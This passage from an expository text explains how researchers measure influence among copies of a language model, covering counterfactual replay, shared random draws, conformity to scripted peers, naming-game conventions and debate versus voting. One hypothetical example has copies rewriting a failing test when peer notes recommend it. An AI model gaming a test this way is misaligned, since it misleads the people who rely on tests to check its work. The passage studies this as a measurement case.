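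Let m be the message that a copy received, c everything else in its context, and y its output. The researcher replaces m with m′, which may be another message or nothing at all. The influence of m is the distance between the output distributions P(y | c, m) and P(y | c, m′). One common distance is the KL divergence used earlier to compare songs' shares, here in bits, with P(y | c, m) as p and P(y | c, m′) as q. Another is

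total variation = ½ Σ |P(y | c, m) − P(y | c, m′)|,

with the sum running over all outputs. Total variation lies between 0 and 1, and for a yes-or-no output it is the change in the probability of yes. KL divergence gives more weight to outputs that would have been rare without the message. It is infinite if the message makes possible an output that would otherwise never occur. The weights and the rest of the context are the same on both sides, so they can't create a difference by themselves.

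Suppose a copy has to say whether a plan is safe. It says yes with probability 0.90 when no peer has commented.

| Peer's message | Probability of yes | Total variation from no message | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – | – |
| Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 bits |
| No | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.08 bits |

A "no" message has ten times the measured influence of a "yes" message, so a single figure for how easily this copy is swayed would be misleading. If the peer is another copy that answered alone, it says yes 90% of the time, and the average total variation is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.095. The receiver's overall probability of yes is then 0.895, compared with 0.90 alone, because the frequent small shifts toward yes nearly cancel the rare large shifts toward no. A researcher who compared only the average answers would see hardly any influence.

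A researcher can estimate the contrast by replay:

1. Restore the receiver's context as it stood just before the reply, along with the model version, the settings and any files.
2. Make a second context that differs only in the message. Check that the message doesn't survive elsewhere, for example in notes where the copy summarized it.
3. Choose categories for the replies, such as yes and no, because long replies almost never repeat word for word.
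4. Generate many replies from each context and compute the distance between the two sets of frequencies.
5. Repeat this for other messages, and weight each result by how often such a message occurs.

Deleting the message can itself change the copy's behavior. If the prompt introduces a peer's answer and nothing follows, the copy may react to the gap. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, warn that neural networks may fail when a researcher blanks out their messages, even if those messages contained nothing useful. It is often better to replace the message with one of similar length on an unrelated subject.

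Sampling adds noise. If a message has no effect and the copy says yes 90% of the time, the share of yes replies will still differ by about 3 percentage points on average between 100 replies with the message and 100 without it. That is not much less than the 5 points in the table for a peer's yes.

### Using the same random draws twice

Much of this noise disappears if both replays use the same random draws. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called Gumbel-Max. At each step, the sampler adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each possible word's probability and picks the word with the highest total. The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each word is picked with exactly the probability the model assigned it. If both replays use the same random numbers, the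 chosen word can change only if the probabilities change.

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) calculated how much sharing draws reduces disagreement between replays. If a reply has two possible values, with probability p of yes in one condition and a higher probability p′ in the other, replays with shared draws disagree with probability p′ − p. Replays with separate draws disagree with probability p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p). For the peer's yes, the disagreement rates are 5% with shared draws and 14% with separate draws. For a message with no effect, they are 0% and 18%.

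The average difference between the conditions is the same either way, but its variance is not. If R and R′ are the two replies, scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, then

Var(R − R′, separate draws) = Var(R − R′, shared draws) + 2 Cov(R, R′, shared draws).

For the peer's yes, the variance is 0.1375 with separate draws and 0.0475 with shared ones. Estimating the effect with a standard error of 0.01 would therefore take 1,375 pairs of replays with separate draws and 475 with shared ones. For the peer's no, sharing draws reduces the number of pairs by only 24%. Sharing helps most when the two distributions are close, which is also when precision matters most.

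Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared different models on the same questions, but the same algebra applies to one model given two messages. In their experiments, shared draws cut the number of samples needed by up to 75% for similar models and made essentially no difference for very different ones. When the answer is a single word and the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can calculate the contrast from them without sampling.

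If the replay starts partway through a reply, reusing the original seed isn't enough, because the first random draw would go to the wrong word. Chatzi and colleagues instead save the random number generator's state at every step. If nobody saved the state, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) offers a way to infer draws consistent with the observed text.

Shared draws can also be used to estimate what a single reply would have been without the message, but the estimate depends on the sampler. Suppose the copy in the example said no after its peer said no. Under Gumbel-Max, the probability that it would have said yes without the message is (0.90 − 0.40)/0.60, or 83%. As Chatzi and colleagues point out, different samplers can have the same output probabilities and still imply different counterfactuals. In this example, the figure could be anything from 83% to 100%.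 *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that the Gumbel method always makes the word that actually occurred more likely in the counterfactual. Here it raises the chance of no without the message from 10% to 17%. The difference between the two distributions is the same under every sampler, so it is safer to report.

### Messages that nobody used

Researchers had already applied this contrast to much simpler agents in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for influencing one another in two apple-gathering games. At each step, they held one agent's view of the game and internal memory fixed and calculated how its next action would have changed if another agent had acted differently or sent a different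 message.

Their reference point was the average response to all the messages the sender might have sent, weighted by their probabilities:

influence = KL divergence of P(y | c, m) from Σ P(m′ | c) P(y | c, m′).

Averaged over messages, this quantity equals the mutual information between message and response in a given context, which is 0.13 bits in the plan example. Mutual information measured from a log can come from a shared cause. That can't happen here because the researcher sets the message while holding the receiver's context fixed.

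Jaques and colleagues found that an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps. If influence among copies is similarly concentrated, replaying a few randomly chosen messages could easily miss the influential ones.

Lowe and colleagues showed that looking only at the sender can be misleading. They distinguish positive signaling, where an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. They trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent's payoff depended on both agents' choices. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see them and exchange a message before choosing. Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. In a second version, the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received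 it.

| Actions available to each agent | Speaker consistency | Speaker consistency with scrambled messages | Games where changing the message had almost no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 89.3% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 97.9% |
| 8 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 99.9% |

The agents announced their actions about as reliably when nobody could receive the messages as when somebody could. The same layers of the sender's network produced both the message and the action, so the two were correlated even when the researchers left the message output untrained. With separate networks for messages and actions, speaker consistency fell to between 0.02 and 0.12.

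The messages were also redundant. A program trained to predict an agent's action from the payoffs did about as well without the message as with it. So if a log shows copies announcing their plans and then carrying them out, that is evidence of signaling, but the other copies may have ignored every announcement or already known the plans.

### Seven scripted peers

In a live group, each peer's message depends on its ability, its random draws and what it has already read. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, removed this variation by writing the peers' answers themselves. They argue that little is lost, because a model receives other agents' words as text in its prompt and can't distinguish a live peer from a scripted one.

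The study tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of the line-matching test that Solomon Asch used to study conformity in people. Each model first answered alone at temperature zero. If it was right, it got the same question in a fresh context, preceded by seven answers that all gave the same wrong letter. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model switched to that letter.

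The average rate was 13.3% when the peers had no group labels. Soffer and colleagues then gave the model and its peers group identities based on an arbitrary color, a model family, or whether they were AI or human.

| Group labels | Wrong peers from own group | Wrong peers from other group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 |
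| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 9.1 |

Asking the models to reason before answering cut conformity to unlabeled peers from 13.3% to 6.7%. With reasoning, neither kind of label had a significant effect on average.

The last column isolates the effect of the message better than the 13.3% does, because only the labels on the peers' answers changed between the two labeled conditions. The 13.3% compares answering alone with answering after seeing unlabeled peers' answers, which also made the prompt longer, and any added text might have turned a lucky guess into a wrong answer. That probably explains only a small part of the 13.3%, because models chose a third answer, neither correct nor suggested by the majority, in just 4.4% of all responses.

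Seven real copies would rarely send these unanimous wrong answers. If a model answers a question correctly at temperature zero, seven copies with the same prompt should also answer correctly. All seven could be wrong when another copy would be right alone only if the copies had different contexts or sampled their answers. The conformity rate therefore corresponds to the large effect of a peer's "no" in the earlier example. To estimate the influence within a real group, a researcher has to multiply that rate by how often such messages occur.

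### When the receiver would have said the same thing

Copies of the same model are more likely than different models to receive messages they would have written themselves. Suppose copy A adds up some figures, gets 4,182, and sends the total to copy B, which puts it in a report without checking. If A had sent nothing, B would have added up the same figures and also reported 4,182. Comparing B's reports with and without the message would therefore show no difference, even though B used the message.

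This is a familiar problem in the philosophy of causation. On a simple counterfactual view, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. But if two stones hit a window at once and either alone would have broken it, neither stone meets that condition. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, one stone breaks the window, and the other would have broken it a moment later. B's report is a case of preemption, with B's own arithmetic as the backup. Such backups are much more common among copies than among people, because another copy with the same task would probably have worked out the same thing.

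Replacing A's message with one that B would not have written can reveal whether B depends on it. If the altered message gives a total of 4,128 and B reports 4,128, B is relying on the message. If B reports the correct total, 4,182, it may have checked the figures only because the altered total looked wrong, so this doesn't prove that it checked the original message.

The researcher can also remove the backup by deleting the figures from B's context, then compare B's answers with and without the message. If B is right 95% of the time with the message and 1% without it, the contrast is 0.94. This shows that B can use the message, but not that it did so when it had the figures. To check that, the researcher can examine B's working as well as its answer. If B adds up the figures when it gets no message and skips the sum when it gets one, the message changed how B reached the total.

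Whether A influenced B depends on what A might have done instead. To explain why the two reports agree, we compare A's message with silence and find that they would have agreed anyway. To find out whether a mistake by A would spread, we compare A's message with one that gives a wrong total. Definitions of listening differ in a similar way. Lowe and colleagues require a message to change the receiver's behavior, while *Emergent Language*, a 2024 survey, also counts messages that the receiver processes and then disregards. Comparing outputs can't detect whether a disregarded message was processed.

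When several peers send the same message, they can also overdetermine a reply, so changing one message may have little effect even if changing several would. When Soffer and colleagues changed one of seven unlabeled wrong answers to the correct one, average conformity went from 13.3% to 14.1%, which is not a significant change. But for the two smallest models, conformity fell from 25.2% with two correct peers to 3.5% with four. Researchers therefore have to change messages in groups as well as one at a time.

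### Effects over a long run

Small effects can also add up. Suppose a copy working alone would rewrite a failing test with probability 0.10, and each peer note recommending the rewrite multiplies the odds by 1.3. One note raises the probability to 0.126, a change that would take thousands of replays to measure well. Twenty notes raise it to 0.95, and removing any one of them lowers it by only about 0.01.

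How long a message's effect lasts depends on what later copies read. Suppose each copy sees only the previous copy's answer about the plan and responds as in the first table. Changing the first message from no to yes raises the next copy's probability of yes by 0.55, the following copy's by 0.55², and the tenth copy's by less than 0.003. Now suppose the copies instead read a shared record that begins with one yes and one no. Each copy says yes with a probability equal to the share of yes answers so far, then adds its own answer to the record. Changing the first copy's answer from no to yes then raises every later copy's average probability of yes from 1/3 to 2/3, so the effect never shrinks.

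Replaying only the receiver can miss much of this. If A's message affected C, and C's message affected B, a replay that reuses C's original message leaves out A's indirect effect on B. Chatzi and colleagues separated direct and total effects in census records of fictional people that a model had written. After changing a person's sex, they estimated the direct effect on income by keeping details such as occupation fixed, and the total effect by letting the model write those details again. For a group of copies, measuring the total effect means restarting the whole group from the moment of the message and letting every copy respond.

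Restarted groups diverge after almost any change. When Chatzi and colleagues renamed the captain in a story from Lyra to Maeve and reused the same random draws, the text matched at first, but Lyra ended up alone and full of regret, while Maeve was reunited with her lost love. A different ending after a message is changed is therefore weak evidence that the message's content mattered.

A reworded message with the same meaning is a useful control for the effect of wording. Suppose a researcher restarts a group 100 times with each of three messages and counts each restart as one observation. If most copies rewrite the test in 60 runs with the original message, 58 with the reworded one and 35 with an unrelated one, the content of the original message raised the rate by about 25 percentage points compared with the unrelated one. Nearly all 300 transcripts would differ in wording, but rewording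 the message barely changed how often most copies rewrote the test.

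## Do copies form conventions together or bring them from training?

A convention is a choice, such as driving on the left, that everyone in a group makes and expects others to make, although another would have worked as well. When a group of copies settles on one, the copies may have influenced one another, or training may have given them all the same preference. Researchers' debate over these explanations has mostly been about one experiment, which is based on a game about choosing names.

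### The naming game

In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to use the same name for something. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the simplest version. Each agent starts with an empty list of names. At each meeting, a speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it. No agent sees the whole group, but after enough meetings they all use one name.

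Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had copies of a language model play a version of this game in populations of 24. When two copies met, each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could read the choices and results of its last five meetings. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a population. The researchers shuffled the list of letters for every copy at every meeting. This avoided the problem in the benchmark described earlier, where groups matched immediately because all the agents saw the names in the same order.

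The experiments tested four models that newer ones have since replaced: Llama-2-70b-Chat, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Matches were rare at first, but populations of every model eventually agreed on a letter. Llama 2, the weakest of the four, was the only model whose populations took longer than 15 population rounds, a measure of time that adjusts for the number of agents. Populations also converged when they had 200 copies or chose from 26 letters.

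### A bias that a single copy doesn't show

Flint Ashery and colleagues checked whether the copies already preferred certain letters by looking at the choices copies made before they had any memory of earlier meetings. When the whole alphabet was available, copies overwhelmingly chose A, and the populations always settled on A. The main experiment used ten letters that did not include A. Among these, Llama 2 and Claude copies showed no significant preference (p = 0.100 and 0.410), while copies of the two Llama 3 models did. Yet in all four models, some letters became the convention more often than others across repeated runs, which the researchers call collective bias.

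They traced its origin in a game with only two letters, Q and M. With no memory, Llama-3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, not significantly different from half. After one meeting, a copy nearly always kept its letter if it had matched its partner and switched if it had not. Averaged over the possible first meetings, the probability of M was still close to half, at 48.7%. After two meetings, it rose to 56.3% because the copy no longer treated the letters alike.

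| After two meetings | First letter was Q | First letter was M |
|---|---|---|
| Matched, then met a partner with the other letter: probability of switching | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Mismatched, switched, and mismatched again: probability of returning to the first letter | 0.451 | 0.848 |

An unbiased copy would have the same probability in both columns, but in both rows the probability is higher for M. As more copies choose M, more of their partners remember succeeding with M, and M's advantage grows.

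The uneven response comes from the weights, so a researcher could find it in a single copy by giving it an invented memory of earlier meetings. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), which studied 16 copies on networks where each had three neighbors, used a first-round check to help rule out a strong initial preference for a symbol. Copies have no memory of meetings in the first round, so this check doesn't rule out a preference that appears only after a copy has read about its first few meetings.

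### Committed minorities

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested whether a few agents could overturn a convention. They filled every copy's memory with successful meetings that used one letter, then introduced committed agents that always chose the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the population ranged from 2% for Llama-3-70B, or about one agent in 48, to 67% for Llama 2. Overturning the letter that the collective bias favored took a larger share. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was between 21% and 25%.

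Because the researchers decided what the committed agents would do, a population's response to them is good evidence of influence. The smallest thresholds need a control, however, because Llama-3.1 populations abandoned their weaker letter even without committed agents. When a model has such a strong bias, a small minority could appear to cause a change that would have happened anyway, so the results should be compared with the same starting population without committed agents.

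### The objection that the models remember the result

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions arose spontaneously. The models' training data probably included research on coordination games, so the copies may have been reproducing a result from that research. To test whether models recognize the game, Barrie and Törnberg gave its rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the setup resembled in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Their answers to the last question were less reliable, though many predicted convergence. GPT-4.1, for example, answered that rational players would stay with the first choice on which they matched.

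Barrie and Törnberg also object that after a success, the experiment's code leaves an agent only the last matched name to choose, which would make it trivial that the agent repeats it. They think a completely new game would be a better test, because changing the labels would not hide this game's structure. They acknowledge that people can have the same problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

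The original researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). They say of the code that retaining a successful name is a standard part of the naming game, and that the interesting question is how pairs that have agreed on different names come to share one. Their later study of group size gives a stronger answer, because agents keep a record of their last five meetings whether or not the names matched, no options are deleted, and almost all the populations still converge.

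On recall, they point out that the models misunderstood the experiment. When they asked several models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, every answer was one opponent. A copy that followed GPT-4.1's advice and stayed with its first success would play well against one partner, but in a population, different pairs would settle on different letters and never agree. The table above shows that after one success and one failure, Llama-3.1 copies usually switched to the letter their latest partner had used instead of staying with their first success.

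This argument is weaker than it looks, because a copy could have learned from the same literature to follow a partner who changes. The reply's other argument is that a committed minority could not succeed if the models were following a script. That is true if the script specifies the final letter, but a minority could succeed if the models were following a remembered rule to choose what recent partners chose.

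The reply concedes that recall may be a serious problem in games with a well-known human result, such as the ultimatum game. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, normally neither gets anything. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* changed the rules so that the second player received 40 points for rejecting an offer, so rejecting any lower offer earns more than accepting it. Only one of 12 models adjusted its rejection threshold correctly. Another began to reject low offers only under the new rules, but used the threshold typical of people, which suggests recall. Others moved their thresholds the wrong way or had none, so failing to follow the payoffs is not always a sign of recall.

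### What training can and cannot explain

The two sides disagree mostly about whether the copies' strategy was new, which is a separate question from whether the copies influenced one another. Copies can influence one another even if they remember their strategy from training. A copy that has learned to adopt its partner's letter after a mismatch is still influenced by its partner, just as a driver who learned the rules of the road from a book still responds to other cars.

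Training could explain why the copies repeat successful choices and follow their partners after failures, and therefore why the populations converge at all. It could also explain why populations settled on A, even if the copies didn't influence each other, since nearly every copy chose A before its first meeting. But it can't explain how 24 copies with no initial preference among ten letters all came to use the same one. If they chose independently, the probability of this would be 10 × 0.1²⁴, or 10⁻²³. It also can't explain why different populations of the same model settled on different letters, since they all had the same training. A random seed shared within each run could produce both results, but then the copies would have matched from the start, and at first they seldom did.

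Collective bias needs both causes. Training makes the copies respond unevenly to certain memories, and their partners' choices put those memories into their contexts.

Mixed populations provide further evidence of influence. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), models from seven families played the naming game together, and the stronger model's convention took over. If each copy had only used the name it brought from training, the population would have stayed divided. The paper explains the result by proposing that models repeat the most common name in their memory, and that larger models do so more consistently. So training determines which model's convention prevails, but only because the other copies respond to the names it uses.

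### Larger populations leave less to chance

In the published version of *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how the outcome depends on the number of copies. (Flint is the lead author of the earlier experiment.) The copies chose between two words at a time, so each meeting had four possible outcomes, and a copy that remembered up to five meetings had 1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365 possible memories. For each memory, they recorded the model's probability of choosing each word, then used these probabilities to simulate populations of any size. Smaller experiments that called the models directly gave closely matching results. The models had to answer before giving any reasons, so the results may not apply to copies that reason first.

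Experiments with GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B used 11 pairs of words. Interaction strengthened some initial preferences, reversed others, and created preferences where there had been none. Given the words "straight" and "gay," a single Llama copy favored "straight," but populations of six or more favored "gay." For "her" and "his," copies of all four models had nearly the same initial tendency, yet populations of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama on "his." A baseline of single answers would not have shown this difference between the models.

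Larger populations were more predictable. GPT-4o copies with no memory had no preference between "White" and "African." The middle row of this table gives the share of their populations that settled on "African." The last row gives the probability that two populations with no contact settle on the same word, calculated as p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share in the middle row.

| Number of copies | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
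|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population settles on "African" | 0.599 | 0.720 | 0.981 | 1.00 |
| Two separate populations match | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

In a small population, a few chance matches early on can decide the outcome. In a large one, such accidents average out, and the copies' uneven responses to memory push every run the same way. For a very large population, Flint and colleagues describe the process without any randomness. If x_k is the share of copies with memory k, then

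dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that a copy with memory i will have memory k after meeting a copy with memory j. The first term counts copies leaving memory k, and the sum counts copies arriving at it. Everyone remembering only one word is a fixed point of this equation, because nothing then changes. For most pairs of words, the population either moves away from agreement on the weaker word after a small disturbance, or would reach it only from a smaller set of starting points.

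The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Large Llama populations often kept using both words instead of agreeing on one when the choice was between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more."

In these large populations, the spread between replicate groups therefore can't be used to test for influence. Groups of a thousand GPT-4o copies settle on the same word every time, as they would if they had brought it from training, even though a copy that has not interacted with others is equally likely to choose either word. The weights and the rules of the game together determine the result, but the copies reach it only by influencing one another.

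### Matching without messages

Copies can also match when they have never met. If two copies choose separately, and p_i is the probability that each chooses name i, they match with probability Σ p_i². With ten equally likely names, this is 10 × 0.1², or 10%. If the model puts 80% on one name and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, it is

0.8² + 9 × (0.2/9)² ≈ 0.644,

or about 64%. The first meetings of a naming game provide this baseline automatically, because the copies have no memories yet. If the match rate rises from 10% to nearly 100%, interaction has a lot to explain. If it starts at 64%, training already explains much of the final agreement.

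People often match each other's choices by looking for an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Two people offered a prize for naming the same number from 1 to 100 would match 1% of the time if they chose at random. They do better because many people choose 1, 50 or 100.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared more than 20 models with people who had taken part in earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each experiment had 14 multiple-choice questions and three sets of instructions. "Pick" asked only for a choice, "guess" rewarded predicting a partner's choice, and "coordinate" rewarded both partners for choosing the same option. The models answered each question 90 times, 30 times for each of three orderings of the options. If m_j of n answers choose option j, the probability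 that two of them match is

Σ m_j(m_j − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

The score is the share of matching pairs multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. With five options, a score of 2 means 40% of pairs match. The following averages combine answers from three Llama models and from two Qwen models.

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
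| Amsterdam, Llama | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam, Qwen | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham, Llama | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham, Qwen | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

People matched little more often than chance when they merely picked, and much more often when they tried to coordinate. The models matched almost as often when picking as when trying to coordinate. Counting only the part of each score above 1, the models' picking scores were 81% to 87% of their coordination scores, compared with 14% to 17% for people.

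One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. Most people chose money when they wanted to coordinate, and their score rose from 1.46 when picking to 4.33 when coordinating. The models' score fell slightly, from 2.8 to 2.71. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list.

The models' habit of choosing options by their position in the list may have raised their scores, because the researchers used only three orderings per question. Suppose a model always chooses the first of five options, and the three orderings begin with different options. Its 90 answers then fall into three groups of 30, which gives a score of about 1.6. These answers match because they share a list order, so real partners who saw separately shuffled lists would match only by chance.

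Sharing a model family raised the scores, as expected if much of the agreement comes from training. A shared instruction also raised them. When the prompt told Qwen to pick what a person from Nottingham would like, its score for picking in the Nottingham experiment rose from 1.99 to 2.47.

### Are copies interacting if each predicts the other?

Suppose two copies have to name the same city, as in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, and each says Paris because it expects the other to. The copies are not interacting, in the sense that neither copy's answer affects the other's. The second would still say Paris if a researcher made the first say Lyon.

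But each copy chose Paris in order to match, unlike the GPT-4o calls in the earlier example, which kept returning 42 when asked for a random number. A researcher can test for this difference by rewarding the copies for naming different cities. Copies that only follow a habit will match as often as before, while copies that respond to the goal should spread out their choices. Identical copies choosing separately from ten names can't get their match rate below 10%, because the chance of a match, Σ p_i², is smallest when all the names are equally likely. The benchmark that changed the ultimatum game also includes a version of the naming game that rewards mismatches.

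When copies don't influence each other, that counts against calling them a group agent. If a hundred copies separately answer "Paris" to the same question, none could have noticed if another had said Lyon, and none could have changed its answer if another had learned something new. The model and the question explain all hundred answers, so there is no need to attribute a decision to the group.

The copies' aim to match gives more support to the idea of joint action, though each copy has that aim separately. Some theorists explain focal points by team reasoning, in which a player asks what "we" should do instead of predicting what the other player will do. A copy that reasoned this way would be treating itself as part of a pair, which is closer to what a claim of group agency requires. We can't tell from the match rate whether a copy did so, because both kinds of reasoning can lead it to choose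 Paris.

In the naming game, by contrast, copies do influence one another, but when Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models about the game, the models answered as though it had only two players. A convention can therefore spread through a population even if no copy is trying to establish one for the whole group.

To learn whether agents share a norm, researchers have to measure the agents' expectations as well as their behavior. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, point out that the same behavior could come from shared expectations, self-interest or imitation. They had agents decide how much of a 10-point allowance to contribute to a common pool, and after every round they privately asked each agent what others typically gave and what one ought to give. Over 20 rounds, the standard deviation of the answers about what one ought to give fell from 0.84 to 0.49 points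 in groups that didn't discuss their contributions, and from 1.01 to 0.32 in groups that did. Asking the questions raised contributions in all four models tested, since the agents could later read their own answers. To attribute shared expectations to interaction, a researcher would also need to ask the same questions of copies that don't communicate.

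## Does communication improve answers beyond what more samples give?

A group of copies that discuss a question may beat a single copy only because the group makes several attempts, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote over separate answers. If a copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote of five copies that never communicate will be correct about 68% of the time. If five copies debate the question and their final vote is also correct 68% of the time, the debate has not improved accuracy, even though the group beats a single copy by 8 percentage points.

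### Five copies debating, five copies voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote over five separate answers, using five copies each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The seven tests ranged from arithmetic to medicine and formal logic. In the simplest form of debate, each copy answered alone, then read all the other copies' answers and revised its own. After two or more rounds, a majority vote decided the group's answer.

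*PACE* averages the results over the 14 combinations of model and test. A single copy was right 67.0% of the time, five copies that debated for two rounds 71.5%, and five copies that only voted 74.7%. Longer debates did worse. For Qwen, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

Debate's entire shortfall against voting comes from the arithmetic test and a set of school math problems. When Qwen answered the arithmetic questions, the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate 76%. On the other five tests, the two methods differed by less than 0.1 points on average. These results are therefore better evidence that debate added nothing to a vote than that it generally makes answers worse.

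The way software extracts answers from replies can also change whether voting or debate scores higher. On the school math problems, Qwen scored 94.0% with voting and 88.7% with debate when every reply ended in a fixed format. With an earlier study's rules for finding the answer in the text, it scored 67.0% with voting and 75.3% with debate. Choi and colleagues warn that such rules can mark a correct reply wrong.

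### Why debate might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each copy counts the answers it reads. A copy gives every possible answer a weight, and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. Let A be the total weight and p the probability of the right answer, so that the right answer has weight pA. After each round, the copy adds 1 to an answer's weight for every copy that gave it, including itself. If N copies are each right with probability p, the expected number of right answers is Np, and the expected new probability is

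(pA + Np) / (A + N) = p.

For example, let p = 0.6, A = 10 and N = 5. If three copies are right, which is the expected number, the new probability is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is still 0.6. Five right answers would raise it to 0.73, and one would lower it to 0.47, but such changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The proof assumes that each copy's belief matches the average belief of the copies it reads, which is true of identical copies that all read one another. It also assumes that copies count answers without judging them. A copy that could tell a good argument from a bad one would give right answers more weight, which would raise its expected accuracy. The theorem therefore describes what happens if copies simply go along with one another, but doesn't prove that they do.

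The data only partly fit the model. Over five rounds of debate, the average accuracy of individual Qwen copies stayed at about 80% on medicine but fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic.

Debate can also make the majority vote less accurate without changing each copy's accuracy. Suppose the five copies in the opening example all adopt the answer of one copy chosen at random. Each copy is still right 60% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls from 68% to 60%.

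To see what a better debate could achieve, Choi and colleagues made copies keep any right answer once they had given it. Qwen's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. However, this rule requires an answer key, and copies working alone would also improve if they could use one to decide when to stop changing their answers. Two versions without an answer key pulled copies toward the majority. They averaged at most 76.3% across the seven tests, compared with 76.9% for Qwen's vote.

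### A baseline with the same budget

*PACE* defines a thread as a series of model calls that each read only the task and that thread's own earlier outputs. A method counts as non-communicating if it consists only of such threads and combines their results with a fixed rule, such as a majority vote. It can use many short threads, one long thread or anything in between, and the threads can use tools or different models. If a model reads all the answers and picks one, the method counts as communicating.

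The baseline's budget matters too, because debating copies spend tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on one another's messages. If K copies take part in T rounds, including the opening answers, and read only the previous round's messages, the debate costs as much as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers. Here r is the share of a separate answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. In *PACE*'s own experiment, five copies debating for three rounds made 15 calls but used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers.

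A group must beat a baseline with at least as large a budget to show that communication helps, while a baseline that does as well as the group on the same budget or less is enough to show that it doesn't. In *Debate or Vote*, the votes used a smaller budget than the debates and did at least as well in 8 of the 14 combinations. *PACE* leaves the other six undecided, since a larger vote might have closed the gap.

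It applies the same rules to nine published studies. Five of them compared the group with both a single answer and several sampled answers. The group beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it did not beat several sampled answers. Most of those 53 gains over a single answer were too small to distinguish from noise. The other 70 aren't necessarily due to communication either, because the sampled answers may have used fewer tokens than the group. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits of multi-agent systems, so these counts can't show how often communication helps in general.

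*PACE* also reports a new test with Llama3.1-8B on difficult multiple-choice questions. Debate answered 56.7% correctly, while a vote over 16 separate answers got 58.1% and used fewer tokens. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favor of voting to 3.5 in favor of debate. The debating copies were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate copies, so unanimity after a debate was weak evidence that the answer was correct.

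### Why identical evidence leaves nothing to add

When all the copies have the same evidence, their messages can't contain new information about the answer. To prove this, let Y be the right answer and S everything the copies have in common, including the question, any documents and the weights. Assume they have no other evidence and get no feedback from outside the group.

1. The first copy writes a message M using S and some random draws. The draws are unrelated to Y, so once S is fixed, the probability of M is the same whatever the right answer is: P(M | Y, S) = P(M | S).
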